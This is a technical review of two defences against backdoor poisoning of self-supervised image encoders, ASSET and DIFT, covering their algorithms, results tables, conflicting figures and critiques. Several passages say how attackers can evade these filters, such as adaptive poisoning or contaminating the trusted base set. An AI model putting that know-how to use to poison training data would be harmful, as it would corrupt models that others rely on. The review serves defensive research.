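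The simplest version of ASSET alternates two gradient steps and uses no helper network. The first step lowers the loss on a batch of base images, which makes their logits flatter. The second raises the loss on a batch from the suspect set. Most images in the second batch are clean and come from the same distribution as the base images, so the two steps roughly cancel on clean images. The first step doesn't offset the second on poisoned images, so their loss climbs. Pan and colleagues alternate the steps because optimising both goals at once was unstable. They found alternation stable in practice but leave its theoretical analysis open.

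Without labels, both steps use the variance. When the suspect images have labels, the second step can raise the ordinary classification loss instead, which gives good detection sooner. Most of the stress tests of ASSET used the labelled version, so they apply only indirectly to pretraining.

The defender also has to choose $k$. For CIFAR-10 the default was 10, the number of classes in the later classification task. Someone pretraining a general-purpose encoder may not know that number. The choice mattered little against CTRL's ripple trigger with SimCLR, where the TPR stayed between 92.6% and 97.4% for 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 logits, although the FPR rose to 2.81% with 1,000.

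### Why the simple version fails when poison is rare

A little algebra shows how much the simple version depends on the poison ratio. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean images, $Q$ that of poisoned images, and $\epsilon$ the poison ratio. The base set follows $P$, and the suspect set follows the mixture $(1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon Q$. Lowering the average loss on the first and raising it on the second amounts to minimising

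$$\mathbb{E}_P[\mathcal{L}] - \Big((1-\epsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\mathcal{L}] + \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathcal{L}]\Big) = \epsilon\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_P[\mathcal{L}] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\mathcal{L}]\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is the separation the defender wants, low loss on clean images and high loss on poisoned ones, but the poison ratio multiplies it. At a ratio of 1%, the useful signal is a hundredth of what it would be if the second batch held only poisoned images, while the random differences between batches of clean images do not shrink. With 128 images in a batch, more than a quarter of the batches would contain no poisoned images.

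Triggers that take many epochs to learn, such as CTRL's ripple, cause a different problem. The detector has to train for a long time, and a large network can then memorise individual images. It ends up with a low loss on the base images and a high loss on everything in the suspect set, clean or poisoned. This breaks the cancellation, which depends on the base images representing clean images in general.

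Pan and colleagues measured the first problem in labelled training with BadNets, the patch attack with false labels. When the attacker poisoned 20% of the training set, the simple version had a TPR of 96.6% and an FPR of 0.83%. When the attacker poisoned only 5%, the TPR fell to 39.0% and the FPR rose to 37.3%, hardly better than flagging images at random.

### A helper network that concentrates the poison

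Both problems would shrink if the defender could run the second step on poisoned images alone, because the factor $\epsilon$ in the formula would become 1 and memorising the images would do no harm. The defender cannot do this, but a batch in which half the images are poisoned would give a signal 50 times stronger than a poison ratio of 1% does. ASSET therefore runs a second, smaller offset inside the first to pick out the most suspicious images in each batch.

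This inner loop begins with the embeddings that the encoder from the first stage gives to a base batch and a suspect batch. A fully connected network $M$ with two layers and 128 hidden neurons reads an embedding and returns a number between 0 and 1. Training pushes the number towards 0 on the base batch and towards 1 on the suspect batch, using the usual loss for two-way classification:

$$\min_M \; -\frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{x \in B_b}\log\big(1-M(x)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B_s|}\sum_{x \in B_s}\log M(x)$$

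Here $B_b$ is the base batch and $B_s$ the suspect batch. Clean images appear in both, so the two losses pull them in opposite directions, while poisoned images appear only in $B_s$ and are pulled towards 1. $M$ is small so that it cannot memorise which image came from which batch. A model this small would be too weak to find a subtle trigger in raw pixels, so it works on the encoder's embeddings.

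With unlimited data, the best possible $M$ would return $q/(p+q)$, where $p$ is the density of base images around a given embedding and $q$ is the density of suspect images there. At a poison ratio of 1%, $M$ would return 0.497 for an embedding surrounded only by clean images. It would return 0.67 where the share of all poisoned images found near the embedding is 100 times the share of all clean images found there, and 0.92 where it is 1,000 times. So the dense clusters that Li, Pang and colleagues found in self-supervised encoders should be useful here even if they lie inside the target class. In practice, $M$ learns from one pair of batches at a time and will fall well short of this ideal.

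ASSET selects suspects by a threshold rather than taking a fixed number, because the number of poisoned images varies from batch to batch. It converts the outputs of $M$ to adjusted outlyingness, a robust statistic that measures how far a value lies from the middle of the batch relative to the spread, allowing for skew. Images with a value of 2 or more go into the second step of the main loop. The images the inner loop selects should be mostly poisoned, but it can miss some poisoned images because each image comes up again in later batches.

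Adding the inner loop raised the TPR against BadNets from 39.0% to 99.5% at a poison ratio of 5%. At 20%, it raised the TPR from 96.6% to 99.9% and lowered the FPR to 0.03%. In further labelled tests, Pan and colleagues varied the amount of poison from 25 images to 25,000, half of CIFAR-10. They tested BadNets and an attack that blends a faint picture into the whole image, and at most 17 poisoned images survived the filter in any test.

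### Where the cut-off falls

After training the detector, the defender has to choose a loss threshold above which an image in the suspect set counts as poisoned. A standard approach, fitting one bell curve to the losses of clean images and another to those of poisoned images, tends to fail here. Clean images are so much more numerous that each curve ends up fitting part of the clean set, and neither fits the poisoned images.

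ASSET fits a single Gaussian to the losses of the lower-loss half of the images. The other half should contain all the poison if the attacker has poisoned no more than half the set. ASSET then checks the full set and discards every high-loss image at which the Gaussian's density is below $10^{-6}$. For a standard deviation of 1, this cutoff is about five standard deviations above the mean. Unlike some earlier filters, ASSET does not require the defender to know the poison ratio.

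Pan and colleagues state that this threshold keeps more than 99.99% of the images that the fitted Gaussian would generate. But the Gaussian describes only the lower half of the losses, so it has a lower mean and a smaller spread than the full clean distribution. If the losses of clean images follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the lower half has a standard deviation of about 0.6, the cut-off falls about 2.3 standard deviations above the true mean, and the filter discards about 1% of the clean images. The share is much larger if the losses have a long upper tail. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the same rule discards about a quarter of the clean images. The threshold alone therefore doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate, because the rate depends on how tightly the detector has clustered the clean losses.

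### What Le Cam's bound guarantees

The theoretical case for ASSET rests on a classical result in statistics, Le Cam's bound. Suppose an image comes with equal probability from $P_1$ or $P_2$, and a detector has to say which. The lowest error that any detector can reach is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \lVert P_1 - P_2\rVert_{TV}\big)$$

where the total variation distance $\lVert P_1 - P_2\rVert_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of images. If no image could come from both distributions, the distance is 1 and the lowest error is zero. Pan and colleagues argue that this holds for clean and poisoned images as long as the trigger does not occur naturally, so a perfect detector exists.

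That is correct but a weak conclusion. The perfect detector flags an image if it belongs to the poisoned distribution, so applying it requires knowing that distribution. A defender with 1,000 clean images and an unsorted mixture does not know it. The bound also applied to the experiments in which spectral signatures found 2 of 2,500 poisoned images, so the existence of a perfect detector is no reason to expect any particular method to come close to it.

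One of the paper's experiments shows this gap by using GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, as the base set for finding BadNets poison in labelled CIFAR-10. The clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images were the same as before, so a perfect detector still existed, but ASSET flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

The number of trusted images the method needs must therefore be found by experiment, and Pan and colleagues list it among the things they do not yet understand. Their tests on labelled data are encouraging. Cutting the base set from 1,000 images to 10 lowered the TPR against BadNets at a 5% poison ratio from 99.5% to 98.2%, and raised the FPR from 0.55% to 1.04%. But BadNets, which uses a visible patch and a false label, is an easy case, and they ran no such test on CTRL or on any unlabelled set.

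### Results on CIFAR-10

For the self-supervised tests, Pan and colleagues used the two patch attacks and CTRL, as they had for the adapted filters. They took the 1,000 base images from CIFAR-10's test set, trained the classifier on half of the remaining test images, and measured results on the other half. The encoder was a ResNet-18, a fairly small network. MoCo V3 is a later version of MoCo.

For the patches, the table follows the paper and counts the triggered test images assigned to the target class instead of giving an ASR.

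| Training method | Attack | TPR | FPR | Attack success without defence | Attack success with ASSET | ACC without defence | ACC with ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Checkerboard | 91.5% | 0.67% | 403 images | 100 images | 84.7% | 84.8% |
| SimCLR | Square | 96.0% | 0.25% | 434 images | 87 images | 84.6% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR | CTRL | 97.4% | 0.69% | 61.4% | 2.47% | 85.3% | 85.9% |
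| MoCo V3 | Checkerboard | 91.3% | 0.49% | 411 images | 95 images | 87.0% | 87.1% |
| MoCo V3 | Square | 96.9% | 0.20% | 374 images | 83 images | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| MoCo V3 | CTRL | 98.2% | 0.32% | 56.3% | 3.70% | 86.5% | 87.9% |
| BYOL | Checkerboard | 95.9% | 0.22% | 455 images | 79 images | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| BYOL | Square | 95.8% | 0.35% | 446 images | 56 images | 85.2% | 85.4% |
| BYOL | CTRL | 94.6% | 0.57% | 39.7% | 4.36% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

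With SimCLR, the average TPR over the three attacks was 95.0%, far above the 25.7% of Beatrix, the best of the adapted filters. The gap is widest on the patches, because the detector can learn to respond to a patch even if the encoder hardly does. (A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, gave similar detection rates.)

In the CTRL attack on SimCLR, ASSET caught about 487 of the 500 poisoned images and missed 13. It also discarded about 342 of the 49,500 clean images, so well over half of what it threw away was poison. An encoder trained on the remaining images had an ASR of 2.47%. With no poisoning at all, the figure was 1.78%. (Li, Pang and colleagues took 10% as the chance level in their clustering experiments. The lower baseline here presumably comes from leaving images of the target class out of the count.)

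Accuracy rose from 85.3% to 85.9%, slightly above the 85.4% of an encoder trained on the full clean dataset. Removing 342 clean images is unlikely to have helped, so the difference is probably noise, and half a point in this table means little. MoCo V3 reached 87.9% after filtering CTRL, compared with 87.2% for clean training, which also looks like noise.

Some backdoor may remain under BYOL. ASSET missed about 27 of CTRL's poisoned images, and the attack success rate of 4.36% is nearly four times the 1.13% of a clean encoder, though still far too low to be of much use to an attacker. With SimCLR, ASSET missed far more of the checkerboard attack's poisoned images, about 212, but they had little effect because the attack was weak to begin with.

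This evidence comes from three attacks, each tested at one poison ratio. ASSET's good results across poison ratios come from labelled training, and the experiments did not include CorruptEncoder, an attack that needs only a few images of the target class.

### Results on ImageNet-100

Pan and colleagues repeated the tests on ImageNet-100, with about 128,000 photographs. The encoder was a small vision transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet-18. For SimCLR, MoCo V3 and BYOL, the TPR ranged from 88.6% to 97.4%, and the FPR never exceeded 0.34%. These are the results for CTRL:

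| Training method | TPR | FPR | ASR without defence | ASR with ASSET | ACC without defence | ACC with ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 92.9% | 0.34% | 25.0% | 1.36% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| MoCo V3 | 91.4% | 0.10% | 23.6% | 2.12% | 68.2% | 68.3% |
| BYOL | 97.4% | 0.21% | 40.9% | 1.44% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

ASSET also reduced the number of images on which the two patch attacks succeeded from between 67 and 290 to between 8 and 19, compared with 6 or 7 for a clean encoder.

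The paper doesn't report accuracy for the target class alone, so its average accuracy figures could hide a large drop there. CTRL's poison ratio of 1% is about 1,280 images here, roughly the size of a whole class. If the attack poisoned only images of its target class, as CTRL normally does, then nearly every image of that class carried the ripple, and a filter with a TPR of 92.9% removed most of the class from pretraining. Even if accuracy on that class fell by 30 points, the average over 100 classes would fall by only 0.3 points.

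### Figures that disagree

Several numbers in the paper conflict. One table gives CTRL's undefended ASR with SimCLR as 61.4% and another gives 81.4%. Both tables give the same accuracy and the same ASR after filtering, so a mistyped digit seems likely. ASSET reduces the ASR to 2.47% in either case, so the discrepancy does not change the assessment of the defence.

For both datasets, some tables list the poison ratio of the patch attacks as 0.5% and others list it as 5%. According to the appendix, these attacks poisoned half the target class, so the correct ratio is 5% for CIFAR-10 and 0.5% for ImageNet-100. The number of images that the spectral filters removed from CIFAR-10 also fits 5%.

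The conflicts between reported false positive rates (FPRs) matter more, because later papers dispute ASSET's FPR. For CTRL with SimCLR and 10 logits, the FPR is 0.69% in the main results (about 342 clean images lost) and 0.07% in the test of different numbers of logits (about 35 lost), with an identical true positive rate. For labelled training with BadNets at a poison ratio of 5%, it is 0.55% in the main results (about 260 lost) and 5.24% in the test of the inner loop (about 2,500 lost).

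### False alarms on clean data

Pan and colleagues' abstract describes ASSET as the first practical backdoor defence for self-supervised learning. Most datasets are not poisoned, so a practical filter must flag few images in clean data. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran ASSET on an unpoisoned, labelled CIFAR-10, and it flagged 37.02% of the images, about 18,500. Confusion training, another filter, which needs labels, flagged 6.59%. Their own method, Telltale, which uses fluctuations in each image's loss late in training to identify poison, flagged 1.24%.

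Gao and colleagues also tested a partial backdoor, which works only on images of a chosen source class. The trigger was meant to make the model classify aeroplanes as automobiles. To keep it from affecting other classes, the attacker also adds the trigger to "cover" images from those classes and leaves their labels correct. ASSET caught 73.38% of the poisoned images, with a false positive rate of 37.52%. Cover images made up 4% of the dataset, so they would account for only about four percentage points of that rate even if ASSET flagged them all and the researchers counted them as benign.

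A different attack, designed to hide poisoned images among clean ones in the embedding space, lowered ASSET's TPR to 65.34%, with an FPR of 24.61%. But in the same paper, ASSET caught 90.72% of the images poisoned by Narcissus, a hard-to-detect attack that leaves labels unchanged, with an FPR of 1.46%. These results are close to the 92.0% and 0.34% that Pan and colleagues had reported, which makes it less likely that a faulty implementation of ASSET caused the other failures.

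The false positive rates of 37.02% and 37.52% are close to the 37.3% that Pan and colleagues measured for the version without the inner loop, when it did little better than chance. The cut-off may discard about this share whenever the detector fails to separate poisoned from clean images and the clean losses have a long upper tail. The one-Gaussian rule can discard more than a third of a clean set if the tail is long enough. Even with no poison present, the inner loop picks the oddest images in each batch, and the main loop then raises their loss.

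A defender also cannot detect poisoning from the share of images ASSET flags, which was about 37% for the clean dataset and about 38% for the one with the partial backdoor.

The objection about partial backdoors may not carry over to pretraining. Those attacks use labels to teach the model which classes should respond to the trigger, and an attacker who poisons an unlabelled set has no labels to use. None of the attacks on SimCLR, MoCo or BYOL in these experiments was partial. The objection about clean datasets is harder to dismiss because the explanation above doesn't depend on labels. The unlabelled version of ASSET raises a different loss, so its false positive rate on a clean set could be higher or lower than 37%. Pan and colleagues trained encoders on unpoisoned data for comparison but did not report what ASSET would have removed from it.

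The two papers that disagree about ASSET each propose their own detector, so another measurement is useful. *RPP* (2026), which presents a detector for datasets with classes of unequal size, tests ASSET against ten attacks and reports false positive rates from 4.3% to 21.3%. Against BadNets, ASSET's true positive rate was 89.9% and its false positive rate was 17.8%, much worse than in the original paper. Its true positive rate against Narcissus was again 92.1%. The unequal classes may partly explain the difference, and *RPP* is not a neutral comparison either, since it also proposes a competing method. Still, two groups outside the original team found far more false alarms than the original team did.

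### Attackers who know about the detector

Pan and colleagues also tested attackers who altered their poisoned images to evade ASSET, again only in labelled training. When the attacker knew every detail, including the base set and the detector's architecture, the TPR fell to 60.6% for BadNets and 36.0% for Narcissus, but it was still 98.1% for the blended picture. The alterations also damaged some of the triggers. After filtering, only BadNets kept an ASR above 50%, at 58.3%, and two other attacks stayed slightly above 20%.

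When the attacker did not know the architecture, the alterations mostly failed. The TPR was at least 83.4% for all seven attacks, and no ASR exceeded 9% after filtering. Keeping the detector's architecture secret therefore helps, though a defence is less reassuring if it depends on a secret.

Against the fully informed attacker, the defender can also train the model to unlearn the images that ASSET has flagged, much as ABL does with its isolated 1%. This brought every ASR below 4%, but accuracy fell from 94.5% to 89.4% for BadNets and, in the worst case, from 93.9% to 71.2%, because the flagged set in that case included many clean images. This form of unlearning reverses the training on labels, so pretraining an encoder without labels would require a different version.

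### The trusted images and the extra training

A base set is only useful if it is clean. In labelled training with BadNets, one poisoned image among the 1,000 reduced the TPR from 99.5% to 85.4%, five reduced it to 78.7%, and ten reduced it to 0.16%. This makes sense because the detector learns to give a low loss to whatever the base set contains, including the trigger.

Drawing a base set of 1,000 images at random from the suspect data is therefore dangerous. At CTRL's poison ratio of 1%, such a sample would contain ten poisoned images on average, the number at which detection collapsed. Pan and colleagues suggest manual inspection or automatic screening, but manual inspection would miss CTRL's ripple because it is invisible to the eye.

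Base images from another dataset are safer if they are similar enough to the training images. With base images from CIFAR-100, a related set of small photographs, ASSET's TPR against BadNets on CIFAR-10 was 98.6%. With STL-10, another set of everyday objects and animals, it was 87.3%, with an FPR of 3.21%. The traffic signs described earlier made ASSET useless. This limits a common use of self-supervised pretraining, in which a company pretrains on web photographs and then builds a specialised classifier, such as one for road signs. Even if the company had a carefully checked set of labelled road signs, it could not use them as the base set.

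The trusted sample may also cover too little of a larger dataset. A random sample of 1,000 images from ImageNet-100 contains about ten from each class, and the false positive rate there was low. A web collection has many thousands of kinds of image, and a sample of that size would miss most of them. The detector would then have no trusted examples to keep the loss on those kinds down, and could flag clean images as poisoned. The experiments stop at 128,000 images, so whether this happens is unknown.

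ASSET takes longer to run than spectral signatures or Beatrix. In labelled training on CIFAR-10, the first model took 1,800 seconds to train on one graphics card, and ASSET's own loops took another 1,800. After the same first run, spectral signatures took 63 seconds and Beatrix took 782. The paper gives no timings for self-supervised training, but there the defender has to complete a full pretraining run on the poisoned data, run the detector, and then complete a second full run on the filtered data. Each pretraining run lasted 600 epochs in the SimCLR experiments.

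## DIFT: finding and removing the backdoor partway through training

ASSET and the density filter both start with a complete pretraining run on the poisoned images, and the defender then discards that encoder. In *DIFT*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this waste by interrupting pretraining partway through. Their method, Density-Based Identification and Fine-Tuning, uses the encoder's current embeddings to look for poisoned images, repairs the encoder, and then continues training it without those images.

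DIFT is designed to stop an attacker who adds the trigger only to images from the target class and has no control over training. The defender runs the training and has ten trusted images from each class, which serve as anchors.

### Dense embeddings far from every class

After each epoch, the encoder embeds all the training images. For each embedding $x_i$, DIFT measures the distance $d_k(x_i)$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and uses the inverse as the local density:

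$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{d_k(x_i)}$$

With $k = 20$, for example, an image whose twentieth-nearest neighbour is 0.1 away has a density of 10, and one whose twentieth-nearest neighbour is 0.5 away has a density of 2. Li, Pang and colleagues found that triggered images form a much tighter cluster than any clean class. Poisoned images should therefore be among the densest, so DIFT takes the densest images as candidates. It finds the neighbours with HNSW, a fast approximate search, to avoid measuring all 1.25 billion pairwise distances in CIFAR-10 after every epoch.

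The choice of $k$ limits how few poisoned images this test can detect. If the attacker plants $k$ images or fewer, the $k$-th neighbour of a poisoned image must be clean, so the density around the poisoned image may look ordinary.

Some clean images are dense too, and because clean images are so numerous, even a small share of them could swamp the candidates. DIFT therefore compares each candidate $x$ with the anchors. It averages the distance from $x$ to the ten anchors of each class and keeps the smallest average:

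$$\mathrm{MinDist}(x) = \min_{c}\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \lVert x - a_{c,j} \rVert$$

Here $a_{c,j}$ is the embedding of the $j$-th anchor of class $c$. A clean image of a dog should lie fairly close to the trusted dog images, while a poisoned image should lie some distance from every class. A Gaussian mixture model fits two bell curves to these distances, and the candidates in the more distant group are treated as suspects. Pan and colleagues found that such a split tends to fail on a whole training set, where clean images vastly outnumber poisoned ones. It is more likely to work here because the density test has already removed most of the clean images.

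In Zhu and colleagues' plot for SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the distances of poisoned and clean candidates are well separated. This is a little surprising, since Li, Pang and colleagues had found poisoned images mixed in with clean images of the target class. A rough calculation shows what the separation requires. Suppose that the clean embeddings of a class lie at a distance $s$ from its centre, in unrelated directions. A clean image is then about $1.41s$ from a typical anchor of its class, and an image at distance $D$ from the centre is about $\sqrt{D^2+s^2}$ from that anchor. Poisoned images therefore stand out only if $D$ is clearly larger than $s$, which places them at the edge of the target class or beyond it, while a tight cluster of them near the centre would pass as clean.

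The strength of the trigger may explain why the poisoned images were far enough out. Li and colleagues, who designed the CTRL attack, used a ripple of magnitude 50 in the training images and 100 to activate the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues give only one magnitude, 100. If they used it in the training images, their trigger was twice as strong there as CTRL's default, and images with a very strong trigger tend to form a separate cluster. The stronger trigger would also help explain why their undefended ASR on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR was 99.0%, compared with the 85.3% that Li and colleagues reported. An attacker who used the weaker ripple in training might be harder to catch.

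### Comparing epochs and spreading the label

Each epoch produces a new list of suspects, and DIFT keeps only the images that also appeared on the previous list. It repeats this until the set stops changing. If a clean image had a 10% chance of being listed in each epoch, a poisoned image had a 95% chance, and epochs were independent, five rounds would keep one clean image in 100,000 and 77% of the poisoned images. Successive epochs resemble each other, so the effect is weaker, but repeated intersection still reduces false alarms while missing more poisoned images.

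To recover the missed images, DIFT uses label spreading, a standard method for extending a few labels to a large unlabelled set. It labels the remaining suspects 1, the anchors −1 and all other images 0. It then repeatedly updates each image's label to a weighted average of the labels around it, giving the closest embeddings the most weight, while the suspects and anchors keep part of their original labels. The images that end up with the label 1 are the final suspects.

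Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of label spreading on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Recall (another name for the TPR) was low before label spreading and high afterwards with all three training methods, and encoders trained without it kept a high ASR. Precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, fell in some cases. The researchers consider this acceptable because the false alarms are few compared with the whole training set. For example, if DIFT found all 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 at a precision of 50%, it would also discard 500 clean images, or 1% of the clean set. But label spreading reaches the nearest neighbours first, and a poisoned image's nearest neighbours are probably clean images of the target class. If all 500 discarded clean images came from that class, it would lose 11% of its 4,500 clean images.

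### Pushing the flagged embeddings apart

By the time DIFT has found the poisoned images, the encoder has already learned the trigger, and continuing to train without those images does not remove the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues left out the repair step, the ASR was still 86.4% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR.

Unlike Anti-Backdoor Learning, DIFT has no classification loss to raise on the images it has isolated, so it attacks the density. It fine-tunes the encoder on the $n$ flagged images alone, minimising

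$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ft}} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\; +\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The first term falls as the average distance between flagged embeddings grows. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, stops the embeddings from growing without limit.

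The second term probably does more than that. Write each flagged embedding as $x_i = m + e_i$, where $m$ is the mean of the flagged embeddings. The mean cancels out of every distance, so the first term has no effect on it. The second term equals

$$\lambda\Big(\lVert m\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert e_i\rVert^2\Big)$$

which shrinks as $m$ approaches zero. The penalty therefore works against whatever the flagged embeddings have in common. That includes the trigger, as intended, but if the flagged images are all Rottweilers, it also includes the features of a Rottweiler. No clean images take part in this step to protect those features, so later training has to restore them from the clean Rottweilers left in the training set.

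MoCo and BYOL train with two networks, but DIFT fine-tunes only the one that the defender will keep. It then copies the repaired weights to the other network, except for those of BYOL's predictor, which has no counterpart there. It also empties MoCo's queue, which still holds embeddings from before the repair. Without the copy, the second network's weights would move slowly toward the repaired ones. At MoCo's usual momentum of $m = 0.999$, they would take about 690 steps to get halfway, or seven epochs of CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 512. During that time, the repaired encoder would be learning to match a network that was not yet fully repaired.

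DIFT then restarts the learning-rate schedule, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The rate normally falls over a run. DIFT resets it to its initial value and fits the whole decline into the remaining epochs. Zhu and colleagues argue that a backdoored encoder already does well on clean images, so further training changes it little and may leave it close to the backdoored solution. This is a plausible reason for large steps, but they support it with a diagram, and the main paper has no experiment that removes only the restart.

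### Results against CTRL

The main experiments use CTRL at a poison ratio of 1%. Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT with their own runs of two defences from Li, Pang and colleagues: the DBSCAN density filter with retraining, and the same filter followed by pruning. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR, in per cent.

| Dataset | Training method | No defence | Filter and retrain | Filter, retrain and prune | DIFT |
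|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 87.4 / 99.0 | 87.0 / 47.4 | 86.0 / 13.1 | 87.0 / 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 82.5 / 97.8 | 80.4 / 51.9 | 78.3 / 14.6 | 80.5 / 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 83.4 / 98.4 | 80.1 / 52.4 | 78.4 / 27.7 | 83.2 / 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 49.4 / 96.2 | 47.9 / 74.7 | 46.1 / 35.3 | 48.1 / 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 46.1 / 95.9 | 44.0 / 65.6 | 42.1 / 29.8 | 45.4 / 0.0 |
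| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 48.9 / 96.0 | 47.8 / 63.0 | 45.9 / 33.4 | 47.9 / 0.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 50.2 / 49.1 | 46.0 / 37.1 | 45.1 / 19.2 | 45.9 / 5.3 |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo | 48.8 / 67.1 | 45.1 / 48.8 | 42.5 / 27.7 | 45.5 / 5.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 49.0 / 53.8 | 44.5 / 41.6 | 42.8 / 22.3 | 44.6 / 3.6 |

On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, DIFT cut the ASR from 99.0% to 2.0%, while accuracy fell from 87.4% to 87.0%. The rerun filter left an ASR of 47.4%, and adding pruning brought it down to 13.1%. DIFT had the lowest ASR in all nine settings, and its accuracy was never more than 0.1 points below the filter's.

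Zhu and colleagues interpret the remaining ASR as a faint trace of the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the 2.0% ASR may just be ordinary classification error. A classifier that gets 13% of images wrong and spreads its errors evenly over nine wrong classes would put about 1.4% of images in any one of them. On ImageNet-100, some of the backdoor probably survives, since the ASRs of 5.3% with SimCLR and 3.6% with BYOL are roughly three times what Li and colleagues measured for clean encoders (1.59% and 1.41%).

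Accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell by 3.3 to 4.4 points, a large drop given that only about half the images were classified correctly to begin with. Interrupting training is unlikely to be the main cause, because the filter retrains from scratch without interruption and lost 3.7 to 4.5 points. Both methods discard images, so a more likely explanation is that they wrongly discard clean ones. The paper's plots of precision and recall cover only the two CIFAR datasets, so they cannot confirm this.

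Triggered images can also still be misclassified when the ASR is low. The fine-tuning step scatters their embeddings, so a triggered ambulance that is no longer classified as a Rottweiler might still not be classified as an ambulance. Li and colleagues found this kind of damage when they pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fitted the classifier to CIFAR-10. With a CTRL-poisoned SimCLR encoder, the classifier was right on 55.7% of clean images and 20.5% of triggered ones. Zhu and colleagues' main results do not include accuracy on triggered images, so they do not show whether DIFT also repairs this damage.

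### The rival filter at a weak setting

The two baseline figures for CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, 47.4% and 13.1%, are close to the 43.8% and 12.6% that Li, Pang and colleagues got with a minimum cluster size of 100. They chose that setting for the combined defence to simulate a badly configured filter, and the similarity suggests DIFT's baselines used the same setting or one like it. With a minimum of 30, their filter left an ASR of 13.3% without any pruning. DIFT would still be ahead of that result, but by about 11 points of ASR instead of 45.

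Zhu and colleagues also say that retraining on the filtered data is ineffective and takes a lot of computation. They are right about the computation, but the evidence suggests that the filter is the weak part. Retraining works well when the filter leaves little poison behind. After ASSET's filtering, the ASR was 2.47%, in the same range as DIFT's 2.0%. A fairer test of the repair step would discard the images that DIFT flags and train a new encoder from scratch on the rest. If that encoder did as well as DIFT's, the gain in the table would come from better detection, and the repair's benefit would be to save computation.

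### When the poison is a whole class

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images in 100 equal classes, so each class has 500 images, the same number that a 1% poison ratio requires. The attacker takes all the poisoned images from the target class, so every training image of that class carries the ripple, unless the poisoned images come from outside the training set. The same is true of any balanced set of 100 classes, such as a balanced ImageNet-100.

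On CIFAR-100, the 500 poisoned images could be all the training examples of the target class, in which case a perfect filter would remove that class from the rest of pretraining. On CIFAR-10, 500 images are a tenth of a class, and 4,500 clean ones remain. The earlier ImageNet-100 experiments with ASSET raise the same difficulty, but DIFT adds to it because its fine-tuning step pushes the flagged images apart and works against whatever they share. If those images were the whole class, no clean images of it would be left to undo the damage.

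Nobody has published the accuracy for the target class, so the size of the loss has to be inferred. If the class had average accuracy, around 50%, and the encoder could no longer recognise it at all, average accuracy over 100 classes would fall by half a percentage point. The real loss may be smaller, because encoders can partly recognise classes that were absent from their training data. Li, Pang and colleagues pretrained encoders on CIFAR-100 and tested them on CIFAR-10, whose classes are different. Accuracy was between 53.3% and 60.7%, which is 25 to 29 points lower than with pretraining on CIFAR-10 itself. If accuracy on one missing class dropped by a similar amount, the average would fall by between a quarter and a third of a point.

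DIFT's losses of 0.7 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-100 are consistent with either estimate. On ImageNet-100, the missing class can account for only a small part of the 3.3 to 4.4 points lost. As with ASSET, readers can infer little about the target class from the average.

The ASR of 0.0% on CIFAR-100 with MoCo and BYOL may be a sign that the fine-tuning damaged the encoder. A clean encoder scores higher, because an ordinary classifier assigns some triggered images to the target class by mistake. Li and colleagues measured 0.46% for a clean BYOL encoder, or 46 of the 10,000 test images, while a rounded 0.0% means fewer than five. The classifier may have almost stopped using that label for triggered images because the encoder lost the class, or because the fine-tuning moved triggered images far away from an otherwise intact class. The published figures fit both explanations.

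The anchors cause another problem, because Zhu and colleagues assume that the defender's trusted images are a clean part of the training data. If the attacker has poisoned all 500 training images of a class, its ten anchors have to come from somewhere else. If the defender sets ten aside before the attack, the attacker can poison at most 490, which is still 98% of the class.

### A theorem that poison barely affects

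Zhu and colleagues argue that dense clustering is inherent in a backdoored encoder, and they offer a theorem as support. It compares the embeddings of two images, $z$ and $z'$, after $K$ training steps, and puts an upper limit on their expected distance. With the terms that involve the poison collected in square brackets, the limit is

$$\frac{2L(K-1)}{B}\left((K-2)\left(s + \frac{D}{B}\Big[1-\gamma^2\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)\Big]\right) + L\right)$$

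$B$ is the batch size, $D$ the largest possible distance between two images, and $\gamma$ the poison ratio. $L$ and $s$ are constants that limit how fast the loss and its gradient can change. $C$ measures how much closer two images become, pixel by pixel, once both have the trigger. A value of 2 means the trigger halves the distance between them.

Poison hardly lowers this limit, so the theorem does not explain the clusters. At a poison ratio of 1%, $\gamma^2$ is 0.0001, so the square bracket lies between 0.9999 and 1 however strong the trigger is. For CTRL, it is exactly 1, because the attack adds the same ripple to every image. This leaves the difference between any two images unchanged (apart from rounding and clipping), so $C = 1$, and the theorem gives the same limit for a poisoned training set as for a clean one.

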